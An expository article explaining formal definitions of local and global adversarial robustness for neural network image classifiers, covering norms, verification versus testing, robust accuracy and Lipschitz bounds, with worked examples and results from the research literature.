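# Local and global adversarial robustness of neural networks: formal definitions and what tests of them show

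## Classifiers, small input changes and what a test can settle

A classifier is adversarially robust if its output stays the same when its input changes slightly, even when an adversary picks the change. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, distinguish this from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain or transmission errors. Some formal definitions of adversarial robustness concern one input and its surroundings, others concern every pair of nearby inputs, and some restrict the scores behind a label instead of the label itself. All of them require a description of what the network computes and a way to measure how much an input has changed.

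### From pixels to a label

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of scores, one for each possible label. For a grey-scale image, the input numbers are pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. The network processes this list in layers. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The weights and biases are set during training and do not change afterwards, so a robustness question is about one fixed function.

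The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without a nonlinear function between them, stacked layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy network with one input, two hidden ReLU nodes and one output. If the weights into the hidden nodes are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are also 1 and −1, the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x. Only one hidden node is active at a time, the first for positive x and the second for negative x, and the network is linear on each side of zero. In large ReLU networks too, each pattern of active and inactive nodes corresponds to a piece of the input space on which the network is linear, and n nodes allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Proofs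 are possible because linear pieces are easy to reason about, but they take a lot of computation because there are so many pieces.

The raw scores that come out of the last layer are the logits. Many classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns logits z₁, …, zₘ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 into roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier's label is the one with the highest score, and softmax keeps the scores in order, so the label is the same before and after softmax.

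The choice between logits and softmax values affects the size of the scores. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged, while multiplying every logit by ten raises the softmax value of 0.66 above 0.9999. Neither operation changes the label. Several robustness definitions limit how far a label's "confidence" may move, and authors use that word for both quantities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the softmax output as a probability. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define confidence as the value of the label's output node, which is the raw score in the ReLU networks they verify. A limit of 0.05 on a softmax value is a very different requirement from a limit of 0.05 on a raw score. The rule that the highest score determines the label is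 also a convention. In the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues study, the lowest score marks the best action.

### Measuring a small change

A norm measures how large a change is by assigning a size to the list of differences between two inputs. Three norms are most common. L0 counts the entries that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest absolute difference. If the four pixels of an image change by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0, the change has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 0.5 and an L-infinity size of 0.4.

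On realistic images the norms can disagree about which of two changes is the smaller.

| Change to a 784-pixel image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The second change is ten times smaller than the first in L-infinity but nearly three times larger in L2. Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance perfectly matches human perception, and they decline to say which is best. A robustness result obtained in one norm therefore may not hold in another.

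The ball of radius delta around an input is the set of all inputs at distance delta or less from it. In L-infinity, the ball is a box in which each pixel's value can change by up to delta, independently of the others. An adversarial example is an input in the ball that the network labels differently from the input at the centre.

That definition compares two outputs of the same network, so a tester can apply it without knowing the correct label of the altered input. This helps with what software engineers call the oracle problem, the lack of an independent source of right answers to test against, which Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, consider especially troublesome for learned systems. However, a network that labels every image "7" has no adversarial examples under this definition, which is why many authors start only from inputs that the network labels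 correctly. The definition also assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball, so delta must be small enough to make that true. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, suggest one principled way to choose it. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the intensity range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences.

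### How robustness became something to check

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date adversarial machine learning to 2004, when two groups showed that a few edits could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that small changes could also fool deep networks, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would switch an image's label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. They also took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, had labelled correctly, and altered each until AlexNet labelled it an ostrich. Many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training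 data, so the flaw was not specific to one training run. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues produced adversarial examples with a single step per image, which took little computation. Shifting MNIST pixels by 0.25, which leaves the digits legible to people, gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes.

These discoveries showed what an attacker could do, but engineers who wanted to put networks into safety-critical machines needed proof that the networks would behave correctly. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), formal verification of networks began with controllers for autonomous systems and later spread to robustness. *Reluplex* covers both. Its test case was a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, in which 45 small networks replaced a lookup table of more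 than two gigabytes. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to prove that the networks contained no faulty behaviour. Their program takes a property written as a logical formula and searches for an input that violates it; if none exists, the property holds. They stated robustness in this form, both for a single input and for all nearby pairs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* explains that verification needs a specification to check the software against and that obtaining one is a key challenge, especially for networks. Robustness can serve as a specification because it is desirable in every network. Zhang and colleagues then carried both definitions into software testing in a survey of 144 papers. They define a bug as any gap between the required and the actual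 behaviour of a learned system, so an adversarial example is evidence of a bug under that definition.

The sections below use the notation of the two 2017 papers by Katz and colleagues. Delta is the largest input change considered, measured in a stated norm, and epsilon is the change in a label's confidence that a definition tolerates. Much of the literature uses different notation. Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) use epsilon for the input radius. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) does too, and it calls the global property (epsilon, delta)-global robustness, which reverses the order of the letters in Katz and colleagues. Before comparing a figure such as "epsilon = 0.1" across papers, readers should check whether it limits the change in pixels or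 in confidence. They should also check the pixel scale, since a change of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### One counterexample against a million passes

Every definition of robustness is a "for all" statement. The simplest one requires the same label at all inputs in a ball. A single input in the ball with another label refutes it, and a sceptic can confirm the refutation by running the network on that input. A passed test rules out a counterexample only at the input tried. The global definitions have the same logic, except that a counterexample consists of two inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes local robustness as a property of one program run and global robustness as a comparison of two.

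Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. The number of possible input pairs is finite, 2⁵⁴, but trying them all at some tens of microseconds per multiplication would take more than 10,000 years. An image classifier can have far more inputs to test, even around a single image. If each pixel of an MNIST digit may stay the same or move up or down by one step of an 8-bit scale, the ball contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. If pixels may take any real value, as most definitions assume, the ball contains infinitely many images.

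Passing many random tests can be nearly worthless as evidence of adversarial robustness, as experiments by Szegedy and colleagues show. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel to the training digits of a small network with two hidden layers, and the noise caused no errors. But changes that they had searched for caused errors on every digit, even though the average size of these changes was only 0.058 on a comparable per-pixel measure.

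High dimension accounts for much of this gap. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that when a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, it can shift by as much as delta × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights, because an adversary can choose every input's change to move the score the same way. Suppose 784 weights all have magnitude 0.1 and delta is 0.05 in L-infinity. The adversary can then move the score by 3.92. If the pixels move by the same amount in random directions, their effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.14, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. Researchers dispute how well this linear explanation describes deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial counterparts lie on different linear pieces, and that the network changes pieces more often along the attack direction than along random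 ones, contrary to what the explanation assumes. Cancellation probably still explains much of the gap, but the case against random testing does not depend on it. If bad inputs fill one billionth of a ball for any reason, a million random draws will miss them all with probability 0.999.

Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. This is one of three ways researchers now check robustness.

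- **Search.** An attack algorithm hunts for an adversarial example, often by following the network's gradients, and a success refutes robustness while a failure proves nothing.
- **Proof.** A verifier reasons from the weights and activation functions about all the inputs in question at once, and it returns one of three results, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists as robustness proved, counterexample found, and inconclusive.
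- **Sampling.** A tester draws inputs at random and estimates, with a statistical margin of error, how often the label changes, which supports a claim about a proportion of inputs but not about every one of them.

The robust radius is the largest delta for which the network keeps its label around a given input. Carlini and Wagner observe that an adversarial example gives an upper bound on this radius and a proof gives a lower bound, though the upper bound may be of little use if the attack behind it is weak. Together, the two bounds can narrow the radius to a small range. Katz and colleagues could place it between 0.025 and 0.05 at one of the five points where they tested an ACAS Xu network.

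## Local robustness: one input and its surroundings

Local robustness is a property of a network at one chosen input. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz and colleagues give what they describe as a common definition, their Definition 1. A network N is δ-locally-robust at a point x₀ if and only if

$$\forall x.\quad \|x - x_0\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x_0)$$

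Here N(x) is the label the network gives to x, and ‖x − x₀‖ is the size of the change from x₀ to x in a stated norm. The formula means that every input within delta of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. It leaves out the correct label, the scores that determine the label, and all inputs farther than delta from x₀. Most of the variants and criticisms below concern one of these omissions.

For example, suppose a toy classifier takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs label A when 3a − b is positive and label B when it is negative. At a = 0.4 and b = 0.4, the result is 0.8, so the label is A. The most damaging L-infinity change of size delta lowers a by delta and raises b by delta, which reduces the result by 4 × delta. The label stays A if delta is below 0.2 and changes to B if delta is above 0.2, so the robust radius at this point is 0.2. In L2, the radius is 0.8/√10, or about 0.25.

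Nobody can calculate the radius of a deep network directly from its weights in this way, but Katz and colleagues note that binary search can find it to any desired precision, given a verifier that can determine whether the network is robust at a given delta. The search works because a smaller ball lies inside a larger one, so a network that is robust at some delta is also robust at every smaller delta. The tester starts with one delta at which the network is robust and a larger one at which it is not, runs the verifier at the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval in which the result changes. At the ACAS Xu point where the radius lies between 0.025 and 0.05, five more queries would narrow the range to less than 0.001. If the verifier runs out of time at some midpoint, the tester is left with the range reached so far.

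Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined the same quantity a year earlier. They call it pointwise robustness and define it instead as the smallest delta at which the network stops being robust.

### Which label has to stay the same

Let h be the classifier, c the function that gives the true class, x the original input and x′ the altered one. Definition 1 compares h(x′) with h(x). Other definitions compare h(x′) with the true class of either the original input, c(x), or the altered one, c(x′). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by what h(x′) must differ from for an attack to succeed. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares the two definitions that use the true class, under names that describe how the classifier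 should behave in the ball.

| An attack succeeds if | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Prediction change | (none) | Only the network |
| h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Corrupted instance | Constant in the ball | The true class of x |
| h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Error region | Exact in the ball | The true class of every x′ |

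The three versions agree if the network labels the original input correctly and the true class is the same throughout the ball. If either condition fails, the same network can be robust under one version and not under another.

Suppose a network labels a handwritten 4 as a 9 and gives the same label to every image in the ball. It satisfies Definition 1, the prediction-change version, because the label never changes, so a proof of Definition 1 does not show that the label is correct. The network fails both of the other versions even on the unaltered image.

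If a classifier is always right and the ball around an input crosses a true boundary between classes, the classifier's label changes inside the ball exactly where the true class does. This counts as a failure under prediction change and constant in the ball, but not under exact in the ball. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case, the parity function, which classifies a string of bits by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true class, so under constant in the ball even the correct function fails at every input as soon as the adversary may flip a single bit.

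The definitions can also give different distances to the nearest adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues calculate these distances for rules that output 1 only if every bit on a fixed list is 1. Suppose the learned rule lists 20 bits, the true rule lists 3, and the inputs are random strings. By their formulas, an adversary must flip 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, but no input is more than four flips away from one that the learned rule gets wrong. Setting the true rule's three bits to 1 makes the correct answer 1, while the learned rule nearly always still outputs 0. The prediction-change definition misses this error because the learned rule's output stays the same.

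Both groups prefer the exact version in principle, but a tester would need the true class of every altered input, which is the oracle problem that Zhang and colleagues describe. Testers usually apply the centre's label to the whole ball instead. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that exact in the ball has received much less study than constant in the ball.

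### A classifier that is perfectly robust and useless

A robustness figure means little without the network's accuracy. A network that labels every image "7" has an infinite robust radius at every input and in every norm, but it is right on only about a tenth of MNIST images.

Constant classifiers are still useful as a baseline. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that when two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error rate of 50% whatever the adversary does. A defended network's error rate under attack must be lower than this before anyone can credit its training with an improvement.

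Real networks can partly resemble the constant classifier. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, compares two ways of turning a network's internal features into a label. The standard final layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class. The alternative picks the class whose average feature vector is nearest in L2. Wang finds that the distance-based layer usually reacts less, in relative terms, to a given change in the features. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it kept high accuracy under small L-infinity attacks that made the standard layer's accuracy collapse, although neither network was trained against attacks. But a layer that reacts less to changes caused by an attack also reacts less to the feature differences that distinguish a cat from a dog.

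### From single inputs to a score for the whole network

Robust accuracy guards against the constant classifier by requiring the right label as well as a stable one. For a classifier f, and test inputs x with correct labels y, it is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \delta \,\big]$$

The network that always answers "7" has a robust accuracy of about 10% on MNIST, the same as its ordinary accuracy. The formula takes the version of local robustness that requires the same prediction throughout the ball and averages it over a test set.

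Published figures estimate this share from above or below. Empirical robust accuracy counts an input as robust if a named attack fails to break it, so the figure is too high when the attack misses an adversarial example that exists. Certified robust accuracy counts only inputs that a verifier has proved robust, and is too low when some robust inputs remain unproved. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 200 of those, and a verifier proves 550 robust. The true robust accuracy on the test images is then between 55% and 70%.

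Robust accuracy does not distinguish a network that fails just inside delta from one that fails at a tenth of it. Bastani and colleagues therefore use a pair of statistics. If ρ(x) is the robust radius at x, then

$$\text{adversarial frequency} = \Pr_x[\rho(x) \le \delta], \qquad \text{adversarial severity} = \mathbb{E}_x[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le \delta]$$

Frequency is the share of inputs at which the network is not robust. Severity is the average radius among those inputs, and a smaller number is worse because a smaller change is enough to alter the label. ("Low severity" usually means mild failures, and so a large number.) Two networks may both fail on 10% of inputs at a delta of 20 pixel levels, one with an average radius of 18 and the other with an average radius of 3. Wang and colleagues follow Bastani and colleagues in treating frequency as more important and using severity to separate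 networks with similar frequencies. Frequency is measured against the network's own label, so an input counts as robust if the network gives it and its surroundings the same wrong label, and the constant classifier gets a perfect score of zero.

In the 2016 paper's experiments, estimates of these statistics depended heavily on the method used. To estimate a radius, Bastani and colleagues looked for the nearest differently labelled point on the linear piece of the network that contains the original input. This is quick, but it ignores nearer examples on neighbouring pieces, so it overestimates the radius and underestimates the frequency. For LeNet, a small MNIST network with 99.08% accuracy, it gave a frequency of 7.15% at a delta of 20 on the 0–255 scale. The optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 1.32% for the same network, and the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues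 found an adversarial example for one image out of 10,000. All three figures are lower bounds on the same unknown frequency, and the last alone would make the network seem almost perfectly robust.

A larger network, trained on CIFAR-10, had 91.31% accuracy but was worse than LeNet on both measures. Its frequency was 61.5%, so most of its labels could be changed. Its severity was 2.82 pixel levels out of 255, compared with 12.4 for LeNet, so a shift of about three levels was typically enough at the inputs where it failed. Further training on adversarial examples reduced the frequency only to 59.6%, though the severity improved to 3.88.

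### How far robustness in one norm carries over to another

Each of these scores depends on the choice of norm. Much of the work on this question uses L1, the sum of the absolute changes, in addition to L0, L2 and L-infinity. If four pixels change by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0, the L1 size is 0.7.

A change's L-infinity size is never larger than its L2 size, which is never larger than its L1 size. A network that is robust at some delta in L-infinity is therefore robust at the same delta in L2 and L1. This guarantee is of little use because testers use far larger budgets for L1. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh allowed L-infinity changes of 4/255 and L1 changes of 2000/255, or about 7.8, so the guarantee covers one five-hundredth of the L1 budget. Moving all 3,072 values in an image by 4/255 produces a change with an L1 size of about 48, which is well outside the L1 ball, so neither ball contains the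 other.

Their experiments used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes had 71.0% robust accuracy against them. This fell to 16.4% when the adversary could choose between an L-infinity and an L1 change for each image, and to 8.7% when it could choose between an L-infinity change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. Robustness transferred better from L1 to L-infinity changes, with a network trained against L1 changes reaching 53.4% robust accuracy against L-infinity ones.

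Training against both L-infinity and L1 changes raised accuracy to 61.1% against an adversary that could choose either kind, which was still lower than the accuracy separate networks achieved against one kind each. A network trained against several kinds of change may not withstand mixtures of them. One trained against L-infinity noise and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the adversary had to pick one, and 56.0% when the adversary could combine a weaker version of each.

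Tramèr and Boneh explain the conflict with an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features are mostly noise, but each is slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

A classifier that reads only the strong feature withstands every L-infinity change smaller than 1, but an adversary can reverse that feature with an L1 change of 2. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right about 98% of the time, and reversing the sum on a typical input takes an L1 change of roughly 200. But an L-infinity change of 0.04 is enough, because it reverses every weak feature's lean at once. The paper proves that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two kinds of change, and a constant classifier already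 achieves 50%. According to the paper, such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorem does not show that image classifiers must face the same conflict.

More recent networks still lose a lot of robust accuracy when the norm changes. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranked them by robust accuracy in L-infinity at 8/255. Averaged over several kinds of change to the input, their robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points below the leaderboard's L-infinity figure. Against the worst kind it was 23.5 points lower, and the models were consistently weakest against L1 changes. (The paper's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but its results section gives 11.2.) The size of the drop depends on the budgets. Talluri's L1 budgets range from 1 to 10, and no rule makes any of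 them equivalent to 8/255 in L-infinity. The direction of the result agrees with the 2019 experiments, and it seems safest to treat a leaderboard position as a measure of robustness in one norm at one delta.

### When delta is large enough to change the true class

A larger delta makes a robustness claim stronger only as long as the true class stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if people see a different class in it but the network keeps its original label. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Under Definition 1, the network's unchanged label counts as robust behavior on this image, even though people would consider the label wrong.

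To produce such images automatically, they searched the data for the digit of another class closest to a given test digit, after small rotations and shifts to line the two up. For L0, they then copied over only some of the clusters of pixels in which the two differed. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on the change. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones did. The evaluators all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 untouched digits.

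These results undermine a robustness proof for an MNIST network by showing that the network often disagrees with people about altered digits, although they reveal no error in the proof. An earlier group had trained the network and proved that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under every L-infinity change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic alterations at that limit, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but agreed with the human evaluators 63% of the time. On the handmade alterations, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess.

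Defences also made networks worse on these images. When an automatic alteration at a delta of 0.4 changed the label people gave an image, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. A defended network, whose empirical robust accuracy at the same delta was 60%, did so 8% of the time, because it had learned to ignore changes that matter.

Choosing a smaller delta only partly avoids the problem, because ranking changes by norm does not match how people rank them. Tramèr and colleagues alter a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways that have the same L2 size. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that people cannot see. Any L2 limit that permits the noise therefore also permits the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer to an image than images of another class is as hard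 as solving the classification task. Anyone with such a distance could classify an image perfectly from its nearest labelled neighbour.

The usual limits for photographs are below 0.4, but they don't leave a huge margin for error. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, about three times the 8/255 that RobustBench uses. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and ImageNet has classes for both. Some altered images have no clear class. Diochnos and colleagues mention images built to fool people who have little time to look, for which "I do not know" would be a reasonable answer. Robustness research on larger models has since included human evaluation, as in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Without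 human evaluation, perfect robust accuracy may be the wrong target, since a network can raise its score by keeping a label that no longer fits the image.

### What a check at single points leaves open

Katz and colleagues name two main drawbacks of Definition 1. The first is that a result holds only for the point checked. In the toy classifier above, the robust radius is 0.2 at a = 0.4, b = 0.4 but only 0.025 at a = 0.2, b = 0.5, and a tester who checked only the first point would not learn this. Katz and colleagues suggest testing points drawn at random from a distribution that represents the inputs the network will receive, which they say may partly reduce the problem. Robust accuracy and adversarial frequency do this with a test set. Testers can use them to estimate how often the network is robust on similar inputs, but not to guarantee that it is robust at the next input, which will usually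 lie outside every ball they have checked.

The other drawback is that a suitable delta differs from point to point. A network ought to keep its label under large changes deep inside the region of one class, but close to a genuine boundary a tiny delta may be the most that can reasonably be required. Suppose the toy classifier's boundary is the correct one. A test that requires a delta of 0.1 everywhere will fail the classifier at a = 0.2, b = 0.5, even though it labels that point and its surroundings correctly. A delta of 0.02 would pass it there, but would be a very weak requirement at a = 0.4, b = 0.4. Someone therefore has to set the value for each point, and the experiments on altered digits show that a plausible value can be too large.

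Katz and colleagues proposed a hybrid definition that eases the difficulty near boundaries by restricting the scores instead of the label. A network is (δ, ε)-locally-robust at x₀ if, for every x within delta of x₀ and every label ℓ,

$$|C(N, x, \ell) - C(N, x_0, \ell)| < \varepsilon$$

where C(N, x, ℓ) is the network's confidence in ℓ, meaning the raw output value and not a softmax probability. The label may change, provided that no score moves by epsilon or more. Suppose the top two scores at x₀ are 0.50 and 0.49, and epsilon is 0.02. The two labels can trade places within the ball without violating the hybrid definition, although they violate Definition 1. If the top two scores are 10 and 0, a drop in the higher one from 10 to 8 violates the hybrid definition but leaves the label alone. Neither property implies the other in general. The hybrid does guarantee a stable label when the top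 score leads every other by at least 2ε, because the leader loses less than epsilon and its rival gains less than epsilon.

The paper presents this version as better than Definition 1, mainly because it applies to any input, including one near a boundary. It reports tests at five arbitrary points of an ACAS Xu network, with delta fixed at 0.018. The network was robust at three points with epsilon at 0.01, at four with epsilon at 0.02, and at all five with epsilon at 0.03. At 0.03, the proof for one point took more than ten hours on a single machine, while each of the other four took less than 16 minutes. The result at two of the five points therefore depended on epsilon, and the paper leaves open how to choose epsilon, delta and the points to test.

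## The (delta, epsilon) definition of global robustness

With the hybrid definition, a tester still has to choose which inputs to check. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues give a definition that covers every pair of nearby inputs in a region at once. Their Definition 2 calls a network N (δ, ε)-globally-robust in an input region D if and only if

$$\forall x_1, x_2 \in D.\quad \|x_1 - x_2\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \ell \in L.\quad |C(N, x_1, \ell) - C(N, x_2, \ell)| < \varepsilon$$

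Here L is the set of labels, and C is again the raw output value for a label. If two inputs in D are at most delta apart, each label's confidence at one must be within epsilon of its confidence at the other. An earlier version by Katz and colleagues in *Reluplex* measures the input change in L-infinity, specifies no region, and also permits a confidence change of exactly epsilon.

Katz and colleagues meant Definition 2 to fix the two drawbacks of Definition 1. One proof covers infinitely many inputs, possibly the whole input space, and the tester sets delta and epsilon only once for the whole region. But the proof is much harder, because a verifier has to handle two copies of the network at once.

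### What the parts of the definition do

Both inputs can be anywhere in D, so a network satisfies Definition 2 exactly when it satisfies the hybrid definition at every point of D, ignoring changes that move an input outside D.

The worst pair in D determines how small epsilon can be, so enlarging D can only make the requirement harder to meet. If D contains every possible 28 by 28 image, most are noise that no scanner would produce, and two noise images are enough to refute the property. Such a refutation is correct but may not matter in use. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, remark that robustness so far from realistic inputs is harmless but of little interest. Katz and colleagues suggest dividing D into parts and checking each part on a separate machine. If the parts do not overlap, no machine checks the pairs whose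 inputs lie in different parts, so neighbouring parts should overlap by at least delta.

The condition applies to every label because the predicted label can change while the original label's score stays the same. For example, if the raw scores of two labels go from 5 and 1 to 5 and 6, the network no longer predicts the first label.

A larger delta and a smaller epsilon make the claim stronger, but Katz and colleagues expect the two to depend on each other. For example, suppose D contains all images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a network gives one image a softmax confidence of 0.99 in "3" and another a softmax confidence of 0.99 in "8". The images are at most 1 apart in L-infinity, so the first can be changed into the second in ten steps of at most 0.1 each. The confidence in "8" rises by at least 0.98 in total, so at least one step raises it by 0.098 or more. At a delta of 0.1, no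 network with these confidences can satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0.098 or less.

### A classifier with one input

Suppose a classifier takes a single number x between 0 and 1 and chooses between labels A and B. Its softmax confidence in B is

$$C(x, B) = \text{sigmoid}(4x - 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4x-2)}}$$

and its confidence in A is the remainder, 1 − C(x, B). The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its argument is 0. The classifier therefore chooses A below x = 0.5 and B above it.

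The confidence in B rises fastest at the boundary, so for a delta of 0.1 the worst pair is 0.45 and 0.55. The confidence is 0.4502 at the first and 0.5498 at the second, a change of 0.0997, and the confidence in A falls by the same amount. No other pair within 0.1 changes either confidence more, so the classifier is (0.1, 0.1)-globally-robust on the whole range from 0 to 1. (On the smaller region from 0.8 to 1, the largest change is only 0.063.)

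Yet the inputs 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels, although they are only 0.02 apart, a fifth of delta, and the confidence in B moves only from 0.49 to 0.51. The definition therefore allows the label to change even when the input changes by far less than delta. A definition that ruled this out everywhere would exclude every useful classifier, since the label has to change somewhere.

### When the label has to stay the same

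As with the hybrid definition, a lead of 2ε keeps the label stable, but Definition 2 extends this guarantee to every point of D. Suppose a network is (δ, ε)-globally-robust in D, and at some x in D the top label t leads every other label by at least 2ε. Then the network gives label t to every x′ in D within delta of x. For any other label ℓ,

$$C(N, x', t) \;>\; C(N, x, t) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; C(N, x, \ell) + \varepsilon \;>\; C(N, x', \ell)$$

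The outer inequalities follow from Definition 2, and the middle one restates the condition on the lead. The version in *Reluplex* allows a change of exactly ε, so the lead has to be greater than 2ε.

At x = 0.7, the toy classifier's confidences are 0.69 in B and 0.31 in A. The lead of 0.38 exceeds 2ε = 0.2, so the label is B at every input from 0.6 to 0.8. The true robust radius is 0.2, the distance to the boundary. A proof for a larger delta would bring the guaranteed radius closer to 0.2. For example, at a delta of 0.19 the largest confidence change is 0.188, and twice that is 0.376, which is still less than 0.38.

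Under the hybrid definition, the guarantee holds only at points where someone has run a verifier. A global proof provides one epsilon for all of D, so a user can then run the network once on a new input and compare the lead with 2ε, without another proof. Inputs near a boundary have small leads and get no guarantee. In the example, every input below 0.398 or above 0.602 has a large enough lead, and the label is unstable at a delta of 0.1 between 0.4 and 0.6, so the guarantee covers nearly all the stable inputs. Few deep networks will have such complete coverage. The toy classifier's scores are steepest at its boundary, whereas a deep network's epsilon may come from a region where the scores are steep but which is far from the inputs that matter.

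With softmax values, a top confidence of at least 0.5 + ε always gives the required lead of 2ε, because the other labels share at most 0.5 − ε. If ε is 0.5 or more, the definition guarantees nothing about labels, because the required lead is at least 1 and a softmax lead is always below 1.

### The link to Lipschitz constants

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If every label's confidence is L-Lipschitz on D, then for every δ, an input change of δ moves each confidence by at most Lδ, so the network is (δ, ε)-globally-robust for every ε above Lδ. The toy classifier's confidences have a slope of at most 1, so L = 1. For δ = 0.1, this gives a bound of 0.1 on the change in confidence, just above the true maximum of 0.0997.

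*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant L. For such a network, dividing the top score's lead by 2L for L-infinity, or by √2 × L for L2, gives a radius within which the label cannot change. The L-infinity rule is the margin result above with ε = Lδ, and at x = 0.7 it gives a radius of 0.38/2 = 0.19. Brau and colleagues stress that a large lead is useless without a known and small constant, because an ordinary network may have a much larger lead and lose it over a much shorter distance. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives an upper limit on L with little computation, but the limit is usually so high that the resulting radius is tiny.

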